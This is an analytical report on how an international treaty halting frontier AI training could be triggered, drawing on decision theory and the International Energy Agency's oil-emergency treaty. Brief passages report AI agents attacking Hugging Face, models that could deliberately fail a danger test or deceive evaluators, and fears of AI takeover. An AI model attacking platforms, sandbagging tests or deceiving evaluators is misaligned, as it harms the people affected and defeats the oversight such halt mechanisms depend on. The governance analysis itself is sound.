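# How an international AI halt would be activated: automatic, delegated and discretionary triggers

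## What activates an AI halt, and three ways to decide it

An international AI halt is a stop, agreed between states, to a defined class of frontier AI training or deployment. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To train a model, a developer runs an automated process on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Deployment means putting the finished model to use. The standard measure of a training run's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years. Most proposals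 for a halt set their threshold in FLOP because more compute tends to produce a more capable model, and outsiders can count chips far more easily than they can judge capabilities.

Some of the strongest advocates of a halt work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, and alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. In MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. On that view, nothing short of a halt is acceptable protection against AI taking control from humans. They add that a government without this fear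 might still want a halt to prevent other harms, such as misuse by malicious actors or mass unemployment.

A government needs less conviction to want the option of a halt than to want a halt. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, also at MIRI, asks whether governments that come to want restraint later will still be able to impose it. He points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while the finished model runs on a cluster of a few. The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, anyone who holds them can copy them, and a state could hardly prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Better algorithms also cut the compute that a given capability requires, by an estimated 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in about two years at the low estimate and in about seven months at the high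 one. Governments' ability to impose a halt therefore weakens over time, at an unknown rate.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term Off Switch for the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI worldwide on demand. A standby agreement is the legal part of such a switch: a treaty whose halt obligations are settled in advance but stay dormant until activated. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues instead makes the halt the default, banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring official approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. States could sign the same text as a standby agreement and start tracking chips at once, while training continued until activation. They would then need a trigger, a rule specifying which event or decision activates the obligations.

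### Four decisions in one halt

An AI halt involves four decisions, which people who speak of "pressing the button" usually treat as one. The finding is the factual conclusion that the condition for a halt has been met. The activation is the decision to halt, which makes the treaty's dormant obligations binding. The scope determines which activities stop, and the ending determines when they may resume. A trigger covers the finding and the activation. The body of the treaty sets the scope and the ending, though both affect how willing states are to allow a halt to be triggered.

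*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) separates finding from activation more clearly than anything else in the AI literature. It proposes a conditional treaty in which AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test models, audit every model above a compute threshold during training. If the institutes determine that a model poses unacceptable risk, signatories must ensure that its development pauses, with no further vote. A treaty could instead leave governments free to decide whether to act on the finding. The choice matters because a minister may trust an institute to establish whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, but not to shut down an industry.

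The scope of a halt is easy to confuse with its activation, since both are often given as a number of FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues call their proposal a "Compute Pause Button" and discuss which thresholds might trigger a pause, but their threshold applies to single training runs. A run above the limit may not go ahead, everyone else continues, and no one has to activate anything. A standby agreement can use a threshold of this kind to define what the halt covers, such as runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and use a different number, an official's decision or a vote to determine when the halt begins. The choice of scope is also contested. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, the limits above which regulation would start range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

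A halt can also be broad or narrow. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes the main goal of a halt as stopping AI capabilities from advancing globally, and adds that the same mechanisms could restrict particular dangerous activities. Barnett and Scher likewise expect an Off Switch to have levels that differ in duration and coverage, and they treat when to use each level as a separate question. One treaty might therefore need several triggers, with a lower bar for a three-month pause on the largest training runs than for a moratorium lasting decades.

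How a halt would end has received much less attention. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with specific criteria for when the whole treaty lapses. They mostly set out how a single state may leave. He recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation that the parties create at the outset specifies the conditions for safe development, with a right of withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. States would presumably be more willing to accept a halt that is easy to trigger if they knew how it would end.

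Every activation rule also has a default, which is what happens if nobody acts or the votes fall short, and drafters can leave it unclear without noticing. Scholefield and colleagues first write that the institutes should be convinced a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and then that a pause follows if the institutes determine that it does. If an institute is undecided, the model should presumably wait under the first wording, but it proceeds under the second. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a rule with a clearer default. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help to build its successors, and that a qualified agency could extend the wait. If the agency does nothing, the work resumes. In most conceivable standby agreements, training continues by default, which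 favours whoever gains from delaying a decision.

### Three triggers

An automatic trigger takes effect when a defined indicator crosses a preset threshold. Members of the International Energy Agency, a body of oil-importing states, agreed in 1974 that they would have to restrain demand and share their available oil if their supply fell short by 7 per cent.

With a delegated trigger, an appointed official or agency decides whether to activate the halt, usually with expert advice. For example, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a public health emergency of international concern after hearing from a committee of experts.

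With a discretionary trigger, the parties themselves decide whether to act, by a political vote when the case arises. For example, the fifteen members of the UN Security Council vote on whether a situation threatens international peace, and if they decide it does, the Council can impose sanctions or authorize force.

A delegated trigger seems to involve at least as much judgement as a discretionary one. A Director-General who weighs patchy reports of a new virus exercises at least as much judgement as an ambassador who votes on a border war. The two triggers differ in who decides. The official acts for the organisation and would breach her office if she decided a case by her home country's interest, whereas governments are expected to vote their own interest. An automatic trigger also depends on judgement, because somebody has to choose the indicator, the number and the method of measurement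 years ahead, and may choose badly. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise their compute threshold regularly, since better algorithms would soon make any fixed figure obsolete. The panel would then have delegated power over the trigger, though it would set the threshold rather than decide each halt.

Existing AI proposals already lean towards one of these three approaches. Scholefield and colleagues would delegate the decision to institutes. Scher and colleagues would give it to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China, because they think a small membership can amend the agreement quickly. Barnett and Scher suggest that the US government, the Security Council or a coalition of states could hold the Off Switch, but they don't choose among them.

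### Speed, manipulability and legitimacy

A halt's total response time is the sum of three intervals. Detection time runs from when a dangerous condition begins to when whoever makes the finding learns of it. Decision time runs from then to activation, and the time to take effect runs from activation until the chips have stopped. An automatic trigger can bring decision time close to zero. It shortens detection time only if its indicator is good, and it doesn't shorten the time to take effect, which depends on whether inspectors know where the chips are and whether anyone can switch them off remotely. A council that can vote within an hour gains little if the evidence has already been in a company's logs for a month.

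The harm from delaying a halt also depends on when the delay occurs. A halt that takes effect in the middle of a training run leaves an unfinished model. If it takes effect a week after the run ends, the finished model can run on a few chips and be copied like any other file. Governments then have to police the use of models as well as their training, a job that Barnett calls substantially harder. The deadline that matters for an AI halt may therefore be the end of a developer's training run, a date that the developer knows and the treaty body may not.

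Manipulability is how easily an interested party can make a trigger fire, or keep it from firing, against its purpose. Both kinds of party are likely to exist. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Whatever the evidence, the state behind has some reason to see an emergency and the state in front has some reason to see none. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet whatever condition would relax the limits, regardless of its intent, and other actors to try to keep the limits on after the danger has passed. The condition that starts a halt would face the same pressures. A developer could evade a compute indicator by spreading one large run across several clusters that are each too small to count. Barnett lists this technique, known as distributed training, among the ways that governments could lose control. An official could be influenced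 through appointments, budgets and private threats. One deal with a member whose support is indispensable may be enough to swing a vote.

A decision is legitimate if those bound by it have good reason to accept it as rightly made. A government can detest a decision and still have good reason to accept it, for example because it agreed to the rule, or because the decision-maker kept to the mandate and knew the subject. After Amodei asked for legal limits on AI, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it, according to Freedom Bunker. He was talking about American regulators, but the complaint has more force against an international body, whose officials no national electorate can remove. Barnett and Scher share some of this concern and list protection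 against illegitimate power grabs among the open problems of an Off Switch. They still think that a switch under collective control, perhaps through a treaty with the same duties for every party, runs less risk of authoritarian rule than a halt that one dominant state imposes on the rest.

### Where things stand in late 2026

No halt treaty is in force, not even a standby one. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and the diplomacy of November 2026 supports that view. A UN conference in Geneva on autonomous weapons, a far narrower subject, ended on 21 November with an agreement to keep talking for two more years and no commitment to binding rules. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes the campaigner Max Tegmark, who counts this as the 14th year of such talks. Euronews' *UN chief urges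 nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that on 24 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to build a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Washington and Beijing have a dialogue and an agreed channel for reporting incidents, but neither requires them to stop anything.

The people who want a stop disagree about its form. The MIRI researchers want a global moratorium that could last decades. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, through American law rather than a treaty. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, writing in Mint in 2026, argue that a global pause on frontier training is feasible and could last a decade or more if states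 ended the production of chips capable of training. They leave policymakers to decide whether to pause.

A second camp wants a slower pace, and Amodei is its most prominent voice. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower growth in capabilities so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further on legislation but ruled out a halt. He called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he added, it would stop. The company has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and for 14 days after it trains a new frontier model it will not use that model to improve the next. The Swedish mathematician Olle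 Häggström considers this next to nothing. He had already compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) corrected the 50 to 85.

Others reject even the slowdown. Le Pogam also objects that rules for frontier laboratories suit companies that can afford lawyers, and that these companies will write the rules and keep newcomers out. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

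Much of the disagreement over feasibility is about whether the United States and China would keep to a pause when each fears falling behind. The Berkeley paper argues that a cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to get well past today's frontier, that a single Dutch firm makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and that states which expect to deal with each other again have reason not to defect. It concedes that a pause would require a thorough census of existing chips and patience from both governments. These arguments address whether a pause would hold once both governments had agreed to it. They explain less about why either would agree, so Amodei's doubt on that point remains.

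His doubt is about a halt now, so it does not rule out a standby agreement. Anthropic's promise to stop if it lost faith in safe development is itself a conditional halt, in which the company decides whether the condition is met and carries out the halt. A standby agreement would put such a condition in a treaty instead of leaving it to the company. The monitoring would also be useful to those who only want to go slower, since by Barnett's account slowing or steering AI development takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it.

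## False alarms, missed alarms and delay

A trigger can activate an unnecessary halt (a false alarm) or fail to activate a necessary one (a missed alarm). A stricter trigger produces fewer false alarms but more missed ones, so a treaty's drafters have to decide how much of each error to accept. Doctors and weather forecasters face the same choice and have a simple formula for it.

### How likely must the danger be?

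Let C be the cost of an unneeded halt, and let L be the loss that a needed halt avoids, after subtracting what the halt itself costs. Let p be the probability, on the evidence at hand, that the danger is real. A body that halts is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. A body that lets training continue is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × L. Halting is the cheaper choice when

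p × L > (1 − p) × C.

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C, and dividing by C + L gives the activation rule:

p > C / (C + L).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If L is 20 times C, it is 1/21, or just under 5%.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the medical version, 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with L and H with C gives the same formula. Clinicians roughly follow it by instinct. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

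Forecasters usually write the threshold as C/L, because they count L as the whole loss and assume that anyone who heeds a warning bears C whether or not the storm comes. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this to Aesop's villagers. Responding costs six of them an hour's work at $10 each, or $60, and the wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, or $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. The villagers would then be right to respond even if as many as 90% of his warnings were false.

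The formula gives wrong answers if the same uncertainty is counted twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe this problem in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the event that the treatment should prevent. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. If p is the chance that a model can help a novice build a pathogen, L must be the average loss from such a model, including cases where nobody misuses it. If p is the chance of an epidemic, L is the loss from an epidemic. An expert panel's estimate of "a 10% risk" is of little use to a decision-maker unless the panel specifies what the risk is of.

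### One alarm or two

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 2% of the frontier models that come up for assessment are dangerous enough to need a halt. A test raises an alarm for 90% of the dangerous models (its detection rate) and for 5% of the safe ones (its false-positive rate). Out of 10,000 models, 200 are dangerous, and the test flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 safe models, so only 180 of the 670 alarms, or about 27%, are correct. Most of the alarms are false, even though the test rarely flags a safe model, because safe models outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1.

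A probability of 27% justifies a halt if L is 20 times C, which makes the threshold about 5%, but not if L is only twice C, which makes it 33%.

Suppose the treaty adds a second test with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first test's. It could then require both alarms for a halt or accept either one. The table shows the results for 10,000 models. The last three columns give the combined cost of unneeded halts and missed alarms, in multiples of C.

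| Rule | Dangerous models halted (of 200) | Unneeded halts | Probability that a halt is needed | Total cost if L = 2C | Total cost if L = 20C | Total cost if L = 100C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never halt | 0 | 0 | – | 400 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| One test, one alarm | 180 | 490 | 27% | 530 | 890 | 2,490 |
| Two tests, both alarms | 162 | 25 | 87% | 101 | 785 | 3,825 |
| Two tests, either alarm | 198 | 956 | 17% | 960 | 996 | 1,156 |

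Requiring both alarms raises the probability that the threat is real to about 87% but cuts detection from 90% to 81%. Accepting either one raises detection to 99% but lowers that probability to about 17%.

When L is 20 times C, accepting either alarm has a higher expected loss than the other two testing rules, even though the 17% probability is well above the 5% threshold. The 17% is an average over two situations. The probability is 87% if both tests raise an alarm but only 3.7% if just one does, because a clean result from a good test is evidence of safety. Halting on a split result is justified only if L is more than about 26 times C. When L is 100 times C, accepting either alarm has by far the lowest expected loss of the four rules.

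These gains require the tests to be independent, meaning that when one errs on a model, the other is no more likely than usual to err on it too. Two institutes that run the same benchmark, or rely on the same logs from the developer, aren't running independent tests. Suppose that each test still has a 5% false-positive rate, but that both go wrong together on 2% of safe models instead of the 0.25% that independence implies. Two alarms then raise the probability to about 45%, not 87%. If the tests always err together, a second alarm leaves the probability at 27%. Shared blind spots also weaken the either-alarm rule, because detection stays near 90% if both tests miss the same models. A developer who learns to deceive one test probably also learns something about deceiving the other.

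False alarms also do harm that builds up over time. Roulston and Smith modelled a public that obeys fewer warnings as more of them turn out false. In their simplest case, where the cost of acting is tiny, forecasters should warn at a probability of about 58% rather than at a very low one. That is close to the 60% at which Britain's Met Office issued its early warnings. The result assumes that confident forecasts are as common as doubtful ones. When Roulston and Smith made confident forecasts rare and the public intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cut the average cost by less than 5%.

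The case of rare events and intolerant users fits an AI halt fairly well, so the model gives little reason to set the threshold far above C/(C + L) just to protect the treaty's reputation. But compliance declines smoothly in the model, whereas a government can withdraw from the treaty altogether after two pointless halts. Drafters could allow for this by adding to C the value of the protection that would be lost if a member left.

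### Disagreement about costs and losses

Two governments can accept the same test result and the same 27% and still disagree about whether to halt, because each has its own C and L. If one government's threshold is 5% and the other's is 33%, they will disagree whenever the probability falls between the two. Similarly, in Djulbegovic and colleagues' model, a patient who gives extra weight to the harms of treatment has a higher threshold than one who doesn't, and neither is wrong.

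The size of C is disputed. In Mint, the Berkeley researchers argue that a pause on training would keep the economic benefits of running existing models, which would make C fairly small. Amodei's reasons for ruling out a pause imply a much larger C. C also differs between states. A state that is behind in the race may gain from a halt even if there was no danger. Its C would then be negative, and it should favour a halt at any probability of danger.

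Estimates of L differ even more. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, would probably kill everyone. On the invented numbers above, anyone who puts L at more than about 4,400 times C should halt even after both tests have found nothing. They have no use for a trigger and would prefer a treaty in which the halt is the default, like the MIRI draft. Anyone who puts L below about 0.15 times C should keep training even after two alarms, so a standby agreement is useful only to governments whose estimates fall between these two figures.

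Governments may also disagree about the starting probability that a model is dangerous. If 0.2% of models are dangerous instead of 2%, a single alarm raises the probability to only about 3.5%, which is too low to justify a halt when L is 20 times C. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the starting probability. Any treaty threshold will therefore be a bargain between governments, which can at most use the formula to see what they are conceding. Stronger evidence makes the bargaining easier, since 87% is above both thresholds in the example.

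### Two clocks

Delay reduces L, because a late halt prevents less harm. How fast L shrinks depends on the danger, and AI dangers develop on at least two timescales.

AI incidents can unfold in hours or days. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (2026) traces the alarm of September 2026 to events such as the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. By OpenAI's account, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. The company did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, so detection alone took more than a week.

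Suppose the benefit of a halt falls evenly to zero over 48 hours (another invented figure). One test has raised an alarm, and the decision-maker can halt now or wait for a second, independent test. Waiting avoids most false alarms but misses some real dangers and lets damage accumulate. If L is 20 times C, waiting is better only if it loses less than about 3% of the benefit, so the second result would have to arrive within about an hour and a half. If L is twice C, waiting is better as long as the result arrives within about 44 hours.

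The second clock measures capabilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the length of task that models can complete reliably has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. A quantity that doubles every T days grows by a factor of 2^(d/T) over a delay of d days. Thirty days is about a quarter of four months, so task length would grow by about 19% during a 30-day delay (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19) and by about 68% during a three-month delay. At the older seven-month pace, it would have grown by about 10% in 30 days.

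Measurement takes up some of this time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that a single evaluation takes one to two weeks or more, during which the trend adds 4% to 8% to the time horizon.

AI progress may be speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take the estimate largely on trust. If the same speed-up applied to time horizons, they would double every two months and grow by about 41% during a 30-day delay.

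The 19% may also overstate the effect of a delay. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of the real research tasks its models could handle grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's curve implies. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. A measure built on tasks that a computer can score will probably overstate progress on work that needs judgement.

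The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But equal percentage increases in the time horizon need not be equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that models get from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. The trend is therefore better suited to estimating the effects of delay than to triggering a halt.

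The smooth curve also does not show when training runs end. A 30-day delay may have no effect if no run ends in that time, but if one does, developers may finish a new generation of models before the halt.

### Rules or case-by-case judgement

Governments can use the formula to decide what to do at a given probability, but they also have to choose when to apply it. They could apply it years ahead and write the result into the treaty, or wait and judge each case separately. Three arguments from law and economics are relevant to that choice, but each depends on premises that may not hold for AI.

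Lawyers call this a choice between rules and standards. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content when they issue it, as with a speed limit, while a court gives a standard its content only after someone has acted, as with a duty to drive carefully. An automatic trigger is a rule, and a clause that permits a halt when a model "poses unacceptable risk" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules are preferable when the same situation recurs often, because a rule costs more to write and a standard costs more to apply.

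Developers would consult the trigger every time they planned a large training run, and a rule they can read in advance is more likely than a standard to change what they do. This weakens the argument that a standard is better because a halt might happen only once. Applying a standard also takes time, which is scarce in an incident that lasts for hours.

Kaplow treats the common objection that rules are crude and cover the wrong cases as a separate matter, because a rule can be as detailed as its drafters like. But drafters can only provide for cases they foresee. A list of conditions drawn up in 2023 would probably not have included hundreds of agents attacking a website to learn how a test was scored.

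The second argument is about keeping promises. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argued that the best policy to promise may no longer be the best one to carry out when the time comes, and that people anticipate this. For example, a government may announce that it will never build flood defences on a plain, to keep people from settling there. But people know that it will want to protect their houses once they are built, so they build anyway. This argument answered an objection that economists had faced until 1977, that a free hand seemed at least as good as any rule. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* describes the reasoning behind the objection, which was that a central banker with a free hand could choose the same policy as a good rule and could also depart from it when circumstances changed.

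A promise to halt AI could fail in the same way. Suppose that a halt would cost 1 today against a loss of 20, so a government promises to act at about 5%. By the time an alarm sounds, companies have spent billions on a run that is weeks from completion, pension funds hold their shares, and the finished model would put the country ahead of its rival. If the cost has risen to 10, the threshold is 33%. The government applies the same formula and lets the run finish. Developers who expect this have little reason to hold back.

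This argument assumes that incentives will shift against keeping the promise, but they could also shift in favour of it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults thought that AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. After a disaster, a government that was free to decide might halt too readily. The argument also assumes that governments will follow the rule. Countries on the gold standard did not stick to its rules, according to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*. If a trigger fires automatically but each government must then order its own companies to stop, governments still have discretion at that later step.

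A treaty has a commitment problem between states as well as between a government's present and future selves. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is also constrained. She proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. A fixed threshold helps with the warning signs because both sides know in advance what counts as one. But each side needs inspections to be confident that its rival's chips have stopped.

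The third argument, Goodhart's law, counts against fixed thresholds. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 about monetary policy, but it is best known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019), following Manheim and Garrabrant, lists four ways this happens, and all four could affect a trigger. An indicator may track danger only loosely, so that some of the highest readings are flukes. The relationship between them may break down at extreme values that nobody has yet observed. The indicator may accompany the danger without causing it, so that lowering the indicator does not reduce the danger. Somebody may also game the indicator, which with a halt trigger would mostly mean pushing the number down.

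However, the popular wording is too strong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the measure and the real goal becomes very large. If very large gaps are common enough (a "long-tailed" gap), optimizing hard for the measure can damage the goal, which they call the strong form of the law. In the weak form, further optimization no longer helps. Their proof assumes that the gap is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and find that the kind of effect stays the same when both the goal and the gap rarely take extreme values.

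For a halt trigger, the question is therefore whether a developer can make the reading very different from the actual danger. That seems plausible for a test that a model could deliberately fail, and less plausible for a count of chips that inspectors can check in person.

Interested parties can also try to influence officials and councils, but a fixed threshold is more vulnerable to manipulation because everyone knows it in advance. Keeping it secret would make it harder to evade, but developers could no longer plan for it and rivals could not check that it had been applied fairly. Letting an official revise it would also make evasion harder, but governments could use revisions to escape their commitment just when an alarm made it hard to keep.

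## Automatic triggers for oil supply, pandemic bonds and stock markets

During the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, industrial countries had no way to share out a shortage. In November 1974, sixteen of them agreed on an automatic emergency trigger for oil when they signed the treaty behind the International Energy Agency (IEA). The treaty is a standby agreement that fixes how much each member would give up in an emergency.

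Even when there is no shortage, each member must hold enough emergency reserves to last 90 days without net oil imports (60 days before 1980) and have a plan ready for cutting oil use. A standby agreement on AI would need similar preparation, such as an up-to-date register of chips and a rehearsed way to switch them off.

### From threshold to activation

The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), the amended version of the treaty, keeps the original thresholds. If the group loses oil supply equal to 7% of its average daily consumption, every member must cut its consumption by 7%, and the members must share the remaining oil. If the loss reaches 12%, every member must cut its consumption by 10%. These rules apply to expected losses as well as actual ones.

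The consumption figure is a four-quarter average that ends one quarter back, which leaves time to collect the data. It stays fixed during an emergency, so falling consumption does not move the threshold. A lagged average works for oil because demand changes slowly. But the middle of the base period is about nine months in the past, and a quantity that doubles every four months, as AI time horizons reportedly do, would grow almost fivefold in that time.

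Another threshold protects single countries. If one member's consumption would fall by more than 7%, the others must send it oil, but only to cover the loss beyond 7%. The first 7% works like an insurance deductible and makes the trigger harder to abuse. A government could create its own shortage by capping petrol prices, which could lead oil companies to sell elsewhere, but its citizens would bear the first 7% of the loss.

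Crossing a threshold does not activate anything by itself. The treaty puts five steps in between:

1. The Secretariat, the IEA's permanent staff, makes a finding that the loss has occurred or can reasonably be expected. It consults oil companies, estimates the loss for each member and informs all of them.
2. Within 48 hours, the Management Committee, which consists of senior government representatives, meets to check the data.
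3. Within another 48 hours, the committee reports to the Governing Board, where every member government has a seat.
4. Within another 48 hours, the Board meets to review the finding.
5. The Board then has 48 hours in which a special majority can stop the measures, activate only some of them or change the deadline. If it does none of these things, the activation stands, and members must carry it out within 15 days.

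The procedure takes at most 8 days from finding to activation and 23 days from finding to full implementation. If the Board does nothing, the measures go ahead, the reverse of the usual default in international organisations.

The special majority is hard to assemble. Each country has three general votes plus votes based on its oil consumption, which together make up its combined votes. To stop measures that follow a loss to the whole group, governments need 60% of all combined votes and about three-quarters of the general votes. To stop sharing with a single country, they need about nine-tenths of the general votes alone. The table converts the general votes into numbers of countries, using the original text in New Zealand's *International Energy Agreement Act 1976*, the 2018 text, and a later text that Latvia published in 2024 on its legal database, Likumi.lv.

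| Text | Countries with votes | Countries needed to stop group-wide measures | Countries that can keep them in force | Countries needed to stop sharing with one member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 16 | 12 | 5 | 14 |
| 2018 | 29 | 22 | 8 | 26 |
| Published 2024 | 30 | 23 | 8 | 27 |

A smaller group of countries can also keep the measures in force if it uses enough oil. In 1974 the United States held 51 of the 148 combined votes, so it could have kept them in force with the help of any one of Japan, Germany, Italy or Britain. Abstentions also help keep the measures in force, because stopping them requires a share of all votes, not just those cast. If the Board does stop the measures, it can later reverse that decision by an ordinary majority, which is easier to reach.

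The treaty's automatic measures do not cover the worst case. Once members should have used half the reserves the treaty requires them to hold, the Secretariat must make another finding, but any further measures need a special majority vote.

### What the trigger would demand

Suppose the group has two members, each consuming 100 units of oil a day. The importer buys all its oil abroad, while the producer pumps 50 units at home and imports 50. A war cuts the importer's supply to 80 but doesn't affect the producer's. The group has lost 20 of its 200 units, or 10%, so each member must cut its consumption to 93.

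Together they may now consume 186 units, but they have only 180, so 6 must come out of reserves. The treaty divides those 6 in proportion to required reserves, which depend on net imports, so the importer's share is 4 and the producer's is 2. That entitles the importer to 89 units of supply (93 − 4) and the producer to 91 (93 − 2). The producer has 100, so it must send 9 to the importer.

A country that has lost no oil must still cut its consumption by 7% and give up 9% of its supply. An AI halt would place a similar burden on a state whose own companies had done nothing wrong.

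The treaty specifies how an emergency ends more precisely than most AI proposals do, so a government that accepts the cuts knows what would end them. When the Secretariat finds that the loss has fallen below the threshold, the measures lapse after a similar series of deadlines unless a special majority votes to keep them. Even without such a finding, a special majority can end them.

### Fifty years without activation

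The formal sharing system seems never to have been activated. It had not run by the mid-1990s, when the IEA wrote its official history. That history records that particular countries had lost 7% of their supply, the treaty's condition for sharing, but that members found other solutions each time. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six emergency actions from 1991 to March 2026. It describes them as collective actions that members agreed on after an assessment, usually to release stocks.

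The first serious test came in 1979, when the Iranian revolution disrupted oil exports. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reported in *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency* (1981) that world petroleum prices rose by 160% even though no shortage reached 7%. The trigger measured lost supply, but most of the damage came from higher prices. IEA members had tried to cut their expected consumption by 5%, but this failed to prevent the crisis.

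An undated Oil & Gas Journal editorial, *IEA's Weakening System*, explains how an oil shortage can fail to set off the trigger. In a working market, a buyer who loses one supplier bids for oil from another. The price rises everywhere, consumption falls, and the shortage spreads so thinly that no single country registers a 7% loss. On this account, the trigger was prone to missing shortages from the start.

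Sweden made the only formal request for activation in that crisis, and the official history covers it in one sentence, noting that no formal action proved necessary. The treaty gave Sweden a weaker position than a country that the Secretariat backs. Any member may ask for a finding, but if the Secretariat doesn't make one within 72 hours, the member must take its case to the committee and then win an ordinary majority on the Board. Inaction then means no sharing, whereas after a Secretariat finding it means sharing goes ahead. In June 1980 the IEA's Executive Director wrote to the national delegations about the procedures for making a finding, including on request, in a letter that the IEA later reprinted among its documents. Sweden's request may have shown that the procedures were unclear.

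The GAO doubted that the system would work even if someone activated it. A test in 1980 had exposed errors in the data, and the treaty had no comprehensive way to settle disputes over the price of shared oil. The US Departments of Energy and Justice, however, thought the same test proved that the system worked. The GAO also concluded that in most disruptions the United States, which held by far the most votes, would have to divert oil to others. In 1981 the Reagan administration's energy secretary told the other members that the formal system should be a last resort, after market forces and the release of stocks.

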